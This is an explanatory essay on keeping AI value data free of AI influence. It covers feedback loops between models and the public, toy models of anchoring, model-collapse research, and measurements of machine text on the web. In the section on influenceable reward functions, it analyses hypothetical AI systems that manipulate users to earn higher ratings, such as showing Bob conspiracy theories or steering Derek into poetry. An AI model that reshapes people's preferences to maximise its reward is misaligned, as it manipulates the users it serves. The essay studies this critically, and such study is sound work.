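# Anchoring AI values in pre-AI and verified human data

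## Why keep value data free of AI influence?

Anchoring AI values in human data means setting aside text, ratings or survey answers that AI has not shaped, and using them to train later AI systems or check them for drift. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want and value. It became a practical concern after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from human writing and judgements, and people now produce a growing share of both with a model's help.

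To keep AI influence out, some proposals freeze a collection of text at a date before ChatGPT. Others filter newer text, or require writers and paid raters to show that they did the work themselves. A few use surveys and moral questionnaires that predate the technology. Only a small part of the literature is about values. Most of the proposals come from people with other concerns, such as the quality of training data or fair competition between AI companies.

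### Where values enter a model

An *alignment target* is whatever developers train an AI system to serve or conform to, such as a set of preferences or a list of principles. The target reaches a model through *value data*, meaning the text, ratings and survey answers that the model learns values from or that developers test it against. AI influence can enter this data at four main points.

Ordinary writing about how AI behaves can act as value data, even if nobody collected it for that purpose, because models learn from it during *pretraining*. In this first stage of development, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, by Burden, Chiodo and colleagues, gives the usual account, in which pretraining supplies the capabilities and human feedback later adds a "layer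 of manners". Newer experiments suggest that pretraining also shapes values. For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the group Geodesic Research raised the share of training text that discusses AI systems favourably, and the rate of misaligned behaviour on its tests fell from 45% to 9%. The effect persisted through post-training, though the group leaves open whether it would survive further post-training.

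In *post-training*, developers show the model examples of good answers and then collect *preference data*, records of which model answers raters preferred. Paid workers do most of this rating, according to Burden and colleagues, but a company with millions of users can also ask its users to choose between two responses. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The companies describe their rating schemes fairly openly, but disclose much less about how they select and train raters or how the raters' backgrounds might affect the results.

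Developers also write principles down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, people state the objectives and a model generates answers that follow them. These answers then replace much of the human rating used before. Chalkidis describes alignment as increasingly reliant on such model-generated data. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) saw the same shift when they annotated 94 widely cited papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. Most of the papers never define values and use preferences as a proxy. So many use models in place of people that Smart and colleagues added a question to their scoring sheet about whether the researchers had consulted any humans.

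Developers and researchers test a model's values with sets of questions called evaluation sets. These need not change the model, but they define what counts as success, and they too can include AI-written text. For *ProgressGym*, a framework for studying moral change, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) drew 1,868 questions from existing moral and worldview questionnaires, then expanded the set to 5,104, partly with scenarios that a model wrote.

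### How a model's influence comes back

The worry is that each new model will learn values that the previous one helped to form. Models shape what people write and think, and people's writing, ratings and answers become the value data for the next model.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, trace the problem to two mistaken assumptions. Developers treat preference data as independent of the model's influence. Users treat the model as an objective third party and overlook what it learned from people like them. Both therefore count repeated views as new evidence. Qiu and colleagues support the hypothesis with a formal model, simulations and real chat logs, but call their evidence preliminary.

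Suppose a chatbot answers questions about assisted dying slightly more cautiously than the public would. Some of its users grow more cautious. Raters drawn from the same public come to prefer cautious answers, and the next chatbot learns from their ratings. Nobody at the company chose this shift, and comparing the chatbot's answers with current public opinion wouldn't reveal it, because public opinion has shifted too.

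Text from a model is not harmful in itself. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), researchers trained models on question-and-answer pairs in which one AI posed as a user and another answered with compassion for animals. The AI supplied the wording, but the researchers picked the value, and others can disagree with their choice. The chain above, in contrast, can install a value that no one picked.

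An *anchor* is a body of value data that developers hold fixed or keep free of AI influence. They can train every new model on it, so that some of what the model learns about human values never passed through an earlier model. Or they can keep it out of training and use it as a benchmark, asking every new model the same questions and checking whether the answers move away from the ones people gave.

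The same data cannot work well for both training a model and measuring its values. A model trained on the anchor will tend to reproduce it, so a good score is weak evidence about the rest of its values. When measurement against an anchor does show a gap, the cause may be AI influence or people genuinely changing their minds since the anchor's date. Such a change produces *staleness*, the gap between the values an anchor records and those people hold now.

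### Written, assisted, influenced

"Free of AI" can mean free of AI-written, AI-assisted or AI-influenced text. A text is *AI-written* if a model produced it, as when a survey worker pastes a chatbot's answer into a form about moral dilemmas. It is *AI-assisted* if a person produced it with a model's help, as when someone drafts a letter to a newspaper and has a chatbot rewrite it. It is *AI-influenced* if a person wrote it alone but a model had already shaped the words or the views, as when someone discusses a moral question with a chatbot for a month and then writes an essay by hand using the chatbot's arguments.

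Hardly any method reaches all three. A detector is a program that estimates from a text's wording whether a model wrote it. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the developer adds to a model's output during generation. A *content credential* is a signed record, attached to a file, of where it came from and how people edited it.

| Method | Keeps out AI-written text? | AI-assisted text? | AI-influenced text? |
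|---|---|---|---|
| Text, surveys and moral datasets from before ChatGPT | Largely, if the dates are right | Largely, if the dates are right | Largely, if the dates are right |
| Detector | In part, with errors in both directions | Sometimes | No |
| Watermark | Only from models that apply one | Only if enough of the model's wording survives | No |
| Legal label or content credential | Only if someone attached it and nobody removed it | Depends on the rule | No |
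| Proof of human authorship | As far as the proof holds | Depends on how much help the rule allows | No |
| Verified raters | As far as the checks hold | In part | No |

The right-hand column matters most for values. The essayist who spent a month talking with chatbots would pass every test in the table except the date. Only text that predates AI is sure to be free of its influence, but such text becomes a more outdated anchor for values as it ages.

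*The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* (Pant, 2025) describes the Human Authored certificate, which the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched in January 2025. It allowed writers to use AI for spelling, grammar, research and brainstorming, as long as a person wrote the text. This rule is reasonable for labelling books, but as a filter for value data it would admit text whose author had used AI during research and brainstorming, when a model is most likely to affect what the author thinks.

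### Low-background steel

Most writing on the subject compares data free of AI influence to steel made before the atomic bomb. Nuclear explosions from 1945 onwards put radioactive particles into the atmosphere, and new steel picked up traces of them because steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. Those traces interfere with instruments that detect faint radiation, so some instrument builders turned to older steel, often from ships. Pant gives the example of the battleship USS Indiana, whose hull plates became part of a shielded room for measuring radioactivity inside the human body.

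The comparison between low-background steel and pre-AI data is almost as old as ChatGPT. Pant notes that the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald made a version of it in a post on 5 December 2022, but associates the idea with another programmer, John Graham-Cumming. In March 2023 Graham-Cumming set up a site, Low-background Steel, that points to sources of content from before AI generation became widespread. Rickard (2023), in *The Low-Background Steel of AI*, added that workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, were already using language models to do their labelling. This matters for value data because it means the problem had reached human judgements as well as prose. More recently Swan, in *Epochs of contamination*, a column for Lab News, compared the Internet Archive and its trillion saved web pages to low-background steel.

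*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) makes a more technical case for keeping old data. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that output, and repeated the process. In such a chain, rare material disappears first and errors build up. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits sorted by tail colour. The damage was minor when the researchers mixed a random tenth of the original data into every round. They concluded that developers need lasting access to the original data and to new text that no model generated. They also suggested that companies across the field share the information needed to establish a text's *provenance*, or where it came from.

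Burden and colleagues, a group of AI researchers and lawyers at Cambridge and several German institutions, turned this into a proposal for a "data trustee", an institution that would store surviving pre-2022 data, gather as much more as possible now, and keep adding material it can verify as uncontaminated. They think data from 2024 may still be clean enough. Their main concern is market power, because firms that ran e-mail, messaging or grammar-checking services before 2022 hold large stocks of human writing that no newcomer can now collect.

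The steel comparison fails in several ways. Instruments can measure radioactivity in steel, but they cannot determine who or what wrote a text. Pant points out that "contaminated" text might mean text with factual errors, lost variety or undisclosed help. Rickard recognized that AI influence might even improve the data, since human-only data has its own mistakes and biases.

The steel problem also largely went away. Fallout declined after the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, manufacturers learned to make low-background steel from scratch, and ordinary new steel now suits most instruments. No similar ban limits AI text. People still write without AI, so the supply of human text isn't running out like the supply of steel from old wrecks, but human text is getting harder to find among everything else. Storing human data also carries risks that leaving steel on the seabed does not.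 Burden and colleagues warn that a huge central archive could leak, be hacked or be deliberately contaminated, and that its keepers would have to stay trustworthy for decades.

The biggest problem with comparing value data to pre-nuclear steel is that people's values change. A steel plate from 1940 shields a detector as well today as it did then because it only has to stay inert, but an anchor has to describe people, so it can become outdated.

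The comparison with steel also holds for indirect exposure, which most people who use it did not intend. Nuclear fallout reached steel through the air, even when the steelmaker had nothing to do with bombs. AI can likewise influence writers who never use a chatbot, through colleagues, newspapers and search results.

### Data quality or values?

Almost everyone in this history wanted good data, open markets or a preserved record, not to protect AI values. Shumailov and colleagues come closest to discussing values when they note that the rare cases a collapsing model loses often concern marginalised groups. Preventing a decline in text quality may not prevent a drift in values. Pant describes experiments in which Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each round's output to it, which avoided the decline that comes from replacing the data. A developer who did the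 same might get a model that writes fluent, varied prose but still moves a little closer each year to its predecessors' opinions, and measures of text quality would not detect the change.

*ProgressGym* uses historical text to help AI keep up with moral change, which is close to the opposite of freezing its values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text dating from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time. They argue that current alignment methods absorb the moral blind spots of the people who supply the feedback, and that a widely used AI could then entrench them. By that reasoning, an anchor from 2021 would preserve the blind spots of 2021. The researchers want algorithms that track how values shift from century to century, predict where they will go next, and avoid holding a population back when human and AI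 values influence each other.

Moral change is a serious objection to any fixed anchor. But the scoring in *ProgressGym* rewards closeness to the values of later centuries, which in effect assumes that later values are better. That assumption is easy to accept for the abolition of slavery but harder to accept as a general rule, especially once later values are partly a product of AI. Even a method for following moral change therefore needs human records from a period that AI did not shape.

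None of these works names a developer that says it anchors its models' values in pre-AI or verified human data. Outsiders would struggle to tell if a developer did use such data this way. Chalkidis found that recent documentation often leaves out how companies collect human feedback, so readers cannot work out how much of a new model's preference data still comes from people.

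## How does a fixed anchor change the feedback between AI and society?

Suppose a developer trained every new model partly on a fixed anchor, a set of data that never changes. A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the effect.

### A toy model of the loop

Put society's values on a line, and let *d* be how far they have moved since the anchor's date. Each round, a developer trains a new model on a mix of data. A share *a* comes from the anchor, which sits at 0, and the rest comes from people as they are now, at *d*. Training also adds a bias *b* of the model's own. The new model therefore lands at (1 − *a*)*d* + *b*, which differs from the public's position by *b* − *ad*. People then move a fraction *h* of the way towards the model. They also change by *c* for reasons unrelated to AI. So in each round *d* grows by

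*h*(*b* − *ad*) + *c*

Let *h* = 0.1, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.01. With no anchor (*a* = 0), AI moves society by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 every round, indefinitely. The bias is small and constant, but its effect accumulates because each new model starts from where the last one left people. After 50 rounds, AI has moved society by 0.1, and people have moved it by 0.5 on their own.

If the anchor makes up a fifth of the training data (*a* = 0.2), AI-caused drift levels off at *b*/*a* = 0.1, as intended. But society's own change also levels off, at *c*/(*ha*) = 0.5, even though people's reasons for changing are as strong as before. Both kinds of change are at about 64% of what they would have been without the anchor after 50 rounds, and about a quarter after 200.

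With no AI at all, *d* would reach 0.5 after 50 rounds. It reaches 0.6 with unanchored AI and only 0.38 with anchored AI, so with these numbers the anchor leaves society slightly further from where it would have gone by itself than unanchored AI does. The anchored model pulls people forward only until *d* reaches 0.1, at about the ninth round. After that, the model lags behind the public and pulls it back. A weaker anchor, with *a* just under 0.08, would bring society to exactly 0.5 at round 50, but nobody could choose that weight without already knowing *b* and *c*.

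Watching *d* wouldn't reveal them, because only the sum *hb* + *c* affects the path. A society with *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.002 would follow exactly the same path, but AI would be the source of five-sixths of the push away from the anchor instead of one-sixth. A fixed anchor slows both kinds of change by the same factor.

The anchor works better for values on which people don't expect to change much. If *c* is zero, the anchor only caps the AI's bias. A fixed anchor is therefore easier to defend for values such as the prohibition of torture than for attitudes to family life, though someone still has to decide which values belong in which group.

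The toy model also leaves out confidence, which matters in the formal model by Qiu and colleagues. In that model, *N* − 1 people and one AI estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes private observations but also double-counts evidence that comes back through the AI. If λ₁ is the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ is each person's trust in the AI, beliefs converge on the truth when (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1. Above 1, the group becomes certain of a false answer, even though correct observations keep arriving. With 100 people, this happens if both trust levels are just over 0.1. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, so large populations don't necessarily cross the threshold.

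Replacing some current preference data with an anchor should lower λ₁ and could in principle bring a group back under the threshold. This is probably the best theoretical argument for anchoring, but it applies most clearly to questions with a true answer, and many questions about values may not have one.

### Refreshing the anchor

The developer could reduce staleness by replacing the anchor from time to time. If the developer in the toy model collects a new anchor from the public every ten rounds, both kinds of change reach about 91% of their unanchored size after 50 rounds, compared with 64% under the fixed anchor. This restores most of society's own change, but it also brings back the AI-caused drift, which no longer has a limit because each new anchor includes all the drift so far.

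Refreshing would work much better if the new anchor came from people whom AI had not influenced. The anchor would then move only by *c* each round. Society's own change would continue at its full rate, while AI-caused drift would still level off at 0.1. But such people are hard to find once most of the public uses AI or reads the work of those who do.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) studies a more detailed version of this trade-off. Each simulated user has a personal assistant that stores a profile of the user's values. At every step, the profile moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, and the assistant pulls the user towards the profile. Friends, random exploration and feedback from a changing environment also influence the user. A λ of zero would make the profile a fixed anchor. If a user's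 values change at a steady rate, it follows from the update rule that the profile lags 1/λ steps behind, so at λ = 0.1 the assistant is always pulling the user towards the values they held ten steps ago.

Tomašev and colleagues conclude that a constant pull of this kind can lock people into values that no longer suit their circumstances, and that alignment should adapt over time. They also describe a "trust trap". In their model, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, so usage stays high even if user and assistant have drifted together toward values that don't fit the world.

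The equations used by Tomašev and colleagues have no counterpart to *b*, the model's own bias, so they capture the harm of holding people to old values but not the benefit of resisting a skewed model. They also score people by how closely their values fit the environment, which makes adaptation look good almost by definition. Someone who kept an unpopular but correct moral view would score badly, even though Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral necessity.

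### Whose preferences should count?

In the toy model, influence is a side effect. A system that plans ahead might also influence people because doing so earns it a higher score. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses that problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step to collect reward. This consists of a set of states, the available actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function.

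Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible "cognitive states" of the person, written θ, which cover preferences, beliefs and anything else that affects how the person judges events. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Often no single course of action is best under the reward function of every θ the person might come to have, so the designer has to choose which reward functions count.

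In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob now rates being shown them at −100, but he will rate it at +100 once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each moment will show him the theories, accepting one bad score to get good scores from then on.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, six of which are most relevant to anchoring. Below, R(θ, *t*) is the score a person in state θ would give to what happens at step *t*, and Σ adds up the scores across steps.

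| Objective | What the AI maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θ, *t*), with θ as it is at step *t* | Pays the AI to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ R(θ, *t*), with θ as it is at the end | Objections from earlier selves count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ, *t*), with θ as it was at the start | Locks in old preferences, or sacrifices the later person to them |
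| Natural shifts | The expected value of Σ R(θ, *t*), with θ as it would have been at each step without the AI | Can still reward influence, and rules out help to improve on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided the AI leaves the course of θ unchanged | Often permits only inaction |
| ParetoUD | An outcome no worse than inaction for every possible θ, and not improvable for one θ without loss to another | Often permits only inaction |

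Initial reward, which judges a system by the preferences a user had when the developer recorded them, is the objective most similar to a fixed anchor. It can give the system a reason to keep those preferences from changing, even though the system seems to gain nothing by changing them itself. If the user was already a conspiracy theorist when his preferences were recorded, the best policy is to keep him one, and to draw him back if he loses interest. Retraining on new preferences may not help, because a user whose preferences have been locked in will ask for more of the same.

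The objective can also push people away from where they started. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI serving his initial preferences talks him into becoming a poet and keeps him one even though he is miserable.

Natural shifts corresponds to the anchor that moves only by *c*. It lets Bob grow out of his views if he would have done so anyway. It doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet without the AI's influence, so the AI still earns its reward by making him one. It also needs a record of how people would have changed without AI, which nobody has for a whole society. Data from before ChatGPT give a starting point, but any changes after that would have to be forecast.

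The two objectives in the last rows avoid these harms by permitting very little. Under constrained real-time reward, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of the examples. It is also the only optimal policy under ParetoUD in Bob's case, because for any other policy, some possible version of Bob would object. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a definitive notion of the best policy when preferences change, and they think designers will have to judge which kinds of influence are acceptable.

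Their examples concern individuals, though they suggest that the framework could extend to a society's preferences. An anchor that makes up a fifth of the training data is also much weaker than an agent planning over many steps to satisfy the preferences of 2021. The lock-in they describe is a risk to the extent that developers turn the anchor into a fixed reward and optimise hard against it.

### Keeping human data in the mix

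The most developed mathematics on retaining old data is about model collapse, the decline that Shumailov and colleagues found in their chain of models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that even a small proportion of AI output in the training data can cause it.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested keeping the old data as a remedy. They trained sequences of small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Errors on test text rose steadily when each round's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The amount of data alone did not explain the difference, because models also got worse, though more slowly, on all-synthetic datasets that grew to the same size.

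If researchers repeatedly fit a straight-line model to its own noisy output, replacing the data each time, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error after the first. If they instead add each round's output to the existing data, the error is the first round's error times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*², a sum that never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). The output of round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the dataset, and because the error is squared, that round adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first.

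A later result sounds even more encouraging. *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026), a Tom's Guide article from June, says that tiny amounts of human data may prevent collapse. It draws on *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), which appeared in Physical Review Letters in 2026. That paper covers exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the coin toss.

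Suppose 70% of people say yes to a yes-or-no moral question. A model learns that share, generates answers, learns from those, and repeats the process. On average the share stays the same, but chance moves it up or down each round, and once an answer is missing from a sample, it can never come back. There is a 70% chance that the model ends up always saying yes and a 30% chance that it ends up always saying no. Adding one human answer per round prevents either answer from being lost permanently, however many answers the model generates.

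But according to the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive, the model's share of yes answers keeps fluctuating around 70%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. With 100 human answers per round, the standard deviation falls to about 3 points. So a single data point prevents collapse but doesn't give a usable record of what people think.

King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) announced that one data point was enough "in all cases". The paper more cautiously states that how much outside data helps depends on the model and the data. The team found similar behaviour in one type of simple neural network but had yet to test larger ones.

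Other papers disagree about how much human data is enough, and none gives developers a percentage to aim for. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing in real data reduces collapse in many classes of model. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions about how models generate output, the original information disappears even when limited outside data is added every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data are not enough, and derives a larger requirement than earlier theory implied.

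### Why a stable distribution can still lose values

A developer who got the percentage right would keep the distribution of text stable, but values could still shift. One reason is that the proof by Gerstgrasser and colleagues concerns random errors, which point in different directions and partly cancel, while the worry about values is a bias that points the same way each time. If every round of output in their straight-line case carried the same small bias, their formula would add it up as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but has no upper limit. After 50 rounds, the total would be about 3.5 times the single-round bias, compared with 50 times if new data replaced the old each round. The toy model's anchor does impose a ceiling, because it remains a constant share of the training data instead of shrinking as output accumulates.

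Stability also doesn't require human data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories in those experiments. Keeping these stories prevented collapse just as human stories might have, because the method preserves whatever was in the original data, including any slant.

Averages can also hide losses. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran the accumulating method on a model that generates faces, it still produced both men and women after many rounds, but stopped producing details such as glasses. A model could similarly lose a moral view held by 2% of people while its overall error barely changed.

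Collapse theory also usually assumes that human data comes from a source that never changes. In the value loop, that source is the public, which AI helps change. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) drops this assumption and links human cognition, data quality and model capability in one small system. In its simulation, heavier reliance on AI can tip all three into a poorer, less diverse state. In that state, fresh human text wouldn't provide an independent correction, because its writers' cognition would have declined along with the models.

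Finally, a model's values are distinct from the range of text it can produce. A good language model can write a plausible speech for or against the death penalty, and a stable distribution preserves its ability to write both in the right proportions. Post-training largely determines which view it acts on when a user asks for advice. A developer could preserve the text of 2021 perfectly and still change the model's advice with a few thousand new ratings.

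## Is text from before ChatGPT free of machine writing?

A *frozen corpus* is a text collection that contains nothing written after a chosen date. For AI-free data, the obvious date is 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Text from before then contains very little chatbot writing, but it contains other machine text, including a lot of machine translation. It can also be hard to prove that a page was written before the chosen date.

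### What changed after November 2022

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured the change for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* They drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has archived samples of the web since 2008. They used an open detector from Pangram to score all 490,000 pages from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI), and counted any page scoring 0.2 or more as showing signs of AI authorship.

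In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages contained machine writing. But many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked only at new pages. They sampled English pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025, and ran Pangram's commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page's oldest saved copy. By mid-2025 the detector classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

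Pew Research Center's methodology describes the two 35% figures as broadly in line. One covers everything dated between ChatGPT's release and July 2026, and the other covers pages that were new more than a year earlier, so the exact match may be partly coincidence.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that the AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages (0.70 against 0.34) and were more similar to each other in meaning. A developer who used recent web text to learn about public attitudes might therefore think they are more positive and uniform than they are.

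The largest study so far estimates a much higher total. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots. After correcting for detector errors, it estimates that 24% of all pages, and 33% of English-only pages, contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

That is more than three times Pew's figure for English, even though both teams used the same open detector. The correction explains only part of the gap. If the detector caught 72% of AI text, as it did on one benchmark, and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, Pew's 10% would rise to about 13%. The rest may come from how the teams used the detector. Visokay and colleagues appear to have set a more sensitive cut-off, and they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text.

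The two studies agree better on where AI text is common:

| Domain | Bestvater and colleagues, early 2021 | Bestvater and colleagues, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.1% | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 0.8% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 0.6% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The Pew figure for .gov in 2026 is very rough because it comes from only about five flagged pages out of 669. Visokay and colleagues also found that AI text was rarest on the web's best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) and most common on the least connected (27.5%), which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. This is a problem for anyone collecting value data, because ordinary people are more likely to write on the small sites. Government and university pages contain less AI text, but they mostly record what institutions think.

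### Why detectors flag pages from 2021

The Pew detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022 as AI-written, though hardly anyone could have used a chatbot to write them then. Most of these are probably false positives. The Pew team also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, which flagged far fewer of the early pages.

Visokay and colleagues ran a stricter check on 20,100 pages from before 2022. An open detector had flagged 1,593 of them as machine-written. A newer commercial model flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593. The open detector's false positives also clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered it more than the writing did.

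These checks can miss text from older models. Dolezal and colleagues tested Pangram's commercial detector on older OpenAI models and found that it missed text from davinci-002 and babbage-002, which continue a passage instead of answering a user. GPT-2 and GPT-3, released in 2019 and 2020, worked the same way. A reading of zero for 2021 is therefore good evidence against chatbot-style text but weak evidence against text from GPT-3. A rival detector, Binoculars, recognised the older models in the same tests, but Visokay and colleagues estimate that it did little better than chance on real web pages, so it can't settle the question.

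Visokay and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-2 and GPT-3 wrote some web text before 2022. They assume the amount is negligible because few people used the models, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. They end their clean period in January 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models entered circulation, ten months before ChatGPT's release. A cautious developer could likewise use only text from before 2022.

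### Machine text before chatbots

Machine translation is a bigger problem than early language models, at least outside the major languages. Free online translation has existed since 1997. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues studied 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages from Common Crawl snapshots taken between December 2017 and February 2020. They matched sentences that were translations of each other and found that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were. They concluded that machines had probably produced the sentences that appeared in many languages. Such sentences make up a large fraction of the web text in less-used languages.

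The most widely translated material is also skewed toward conversation and opinion. Linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic, and this category made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in just one other language, but 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more languages. When the researchers searched online for a sample of these opinion sentences, most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken seriously at work or deciding to be happy. The articles seemed to have been written in English and translated in bulk to earn advertising money.

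Suppose a developer wanted a record of moral attitudes among speakers of a small language and chose web text from 2019 to avoid AI. Much of the advice and opinion in it could be low-quality English self-help, machine-translated into the language, that no speaker wrote or believed. The record would then reflect the values of the English writers rather than those of the speakers.

English collections contain machine text too. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used training set filtered from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. Google Patents, which uses machine translation to put foreign patents into English, contributed more text than any other website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, although applicants may have supplied some of the translations themselves. Some older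 patents had gone through both text-recognition software and machine translation. This matters for language quality but very little for values, since patents contain few moral opinions.

Automated spam also predates chatbots. *Project Analyzing Human Language Usage Shuts Down*, a short commentary, argues that such spam used to be easier to identify and set aside. This seems only partly true, because the articles that Thompson and colleagues traced were in English fluent enough to pass as ordinary writing.

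Search engines influenced text that people wrote themselves. In a discussion thread that tomthe started, titled *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, one commenter complained that writers had long used single-sentence paragraphs and repeated keywords to rank higher on Google. This is one reader's opinion, unsupported by measurements, but writers did have an incentive to rank well. Much web writing from before 2022 was aimed partly at an algorithm, so in the broadest sense it was not free of machine influence.

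Even so, most of this older machine text threatens an anchor less than chatbot writing does. A translation system passes on a human author's views, sometimes to the wrong audience, and a ranking system rewards a format. Neither was trained to advise millions of people on how to live. Before ChatGPT, few people talked to models trained to do this, so the feedback loop between AI and the public had hardly begun.

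### How to date a page

A web page dated before ChatGPT can still contain AI-assisted text. Suppose an author publishes a blog post about euthanasia in April 2019, rewrites it with a chatbot in 2024, and leaves the original date at the top. If Common Crawl saves the page in July 2026, anyone who relies on the date shown will classify the rewritten text as written in 2019.

Only 10% to 15% of the pages in the Pew samples had a publication date in their code, so a developer who required one would have to discard most of the web.

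A crawl date is more reliable than the date shown on the page because a copy saved in October 2022 can't contain anything written later. The safest way to collect the euthanasia post is therefore to take its text from a copy saved before the cutoff, not from the live page.

Archives can also narrow down when a page first appeared. Dodge and colleagues looked up a million C4 addresses in the Internet Archive and used the earliest capture of each to estimate its date. By that measure, 92% of the pages came from 2011 to 2019, with some going back another decade. But the Archive held only about 65% of C4's addresses and sometimes saved a page many months after its creation.

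It also dates only the page's address, so the text may be newer. C4's text comes from the April 2019 crawl, and by then an owner could have rewritten a page first saved in 2012. Dolezal and colleagues avoided this problem by reading the oldest saved copy itself. With that method, a late capture makes a page look newer than it is, so a frozen corpus might lose some eligible text but wouldn't admit any from after the cutoff. When text from after the cutoff does get into a corpus, it is one form of temporal leakage, which can also affect models trained on the corpus.

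The date of a web crawl doesn't show when the text was written. A snapshot from 2022 mixes that year's opinions with those of the previous two decades, so even if it contains no chatbot text, it isn't a record of what people thought in 2022.

### What the frozen collections hold

John Graham-Cumming's Low-background Steel site points to several older sources, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022. The main options differ more in what they record than in how free of AI they are:

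| Collection | Contents | Date of the text | Main weakness as value data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia copy | Encyclopaedia articles | Up to August 2022 | Editors aim for neutrality, so it contains few personal opinions |
| Common Crawl snapshots | Billions of web pages each | Any cutoff since 2008 | Spam, machine translation and mixed dates |
| Project Gutenberg | Free e-books, mostly out of copyright in the US | Mostly before 1931 | Views of published authors from long ago |
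| Institutional Books | 983,004 public-domain volumes | Mostly 1820–1920 | Old views, scanning errors and many missing dates |

Common Crawl is the only one of these with a broad range of recent writing. Its last snapshot completed before ChatGPT's release ran from 24 September to 8 October 2022 and holds 3.15 billion pages (Nagel, 2022, *September/October 2022 crawl archive now available*). The next snapshot is easy to include by mistake because it ran from 26 November to 10 December, starting before the release and finishing after it (Common Crawl, 2022, *November/December 2022 crawl archive now available*).

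By early 2023 the archive held 240 billion page captures, but Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*, described them as "sample crawls, not a comprehensive crawl". The crawls leave out pages behind logins and, as Visokay and colleagues note, many of the major social media platforms. Many people argue about right and wrong on those platforms.

*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented of the book collections, built from Harvard Library volumes scanned with Google from 2006 onwards. The collection contains 242 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, in more than 250 languages. The original books are too old to have been influenced by chatbots, but software turned the page images into text, and the dataset includes both that raw output and a cleaned-up version.

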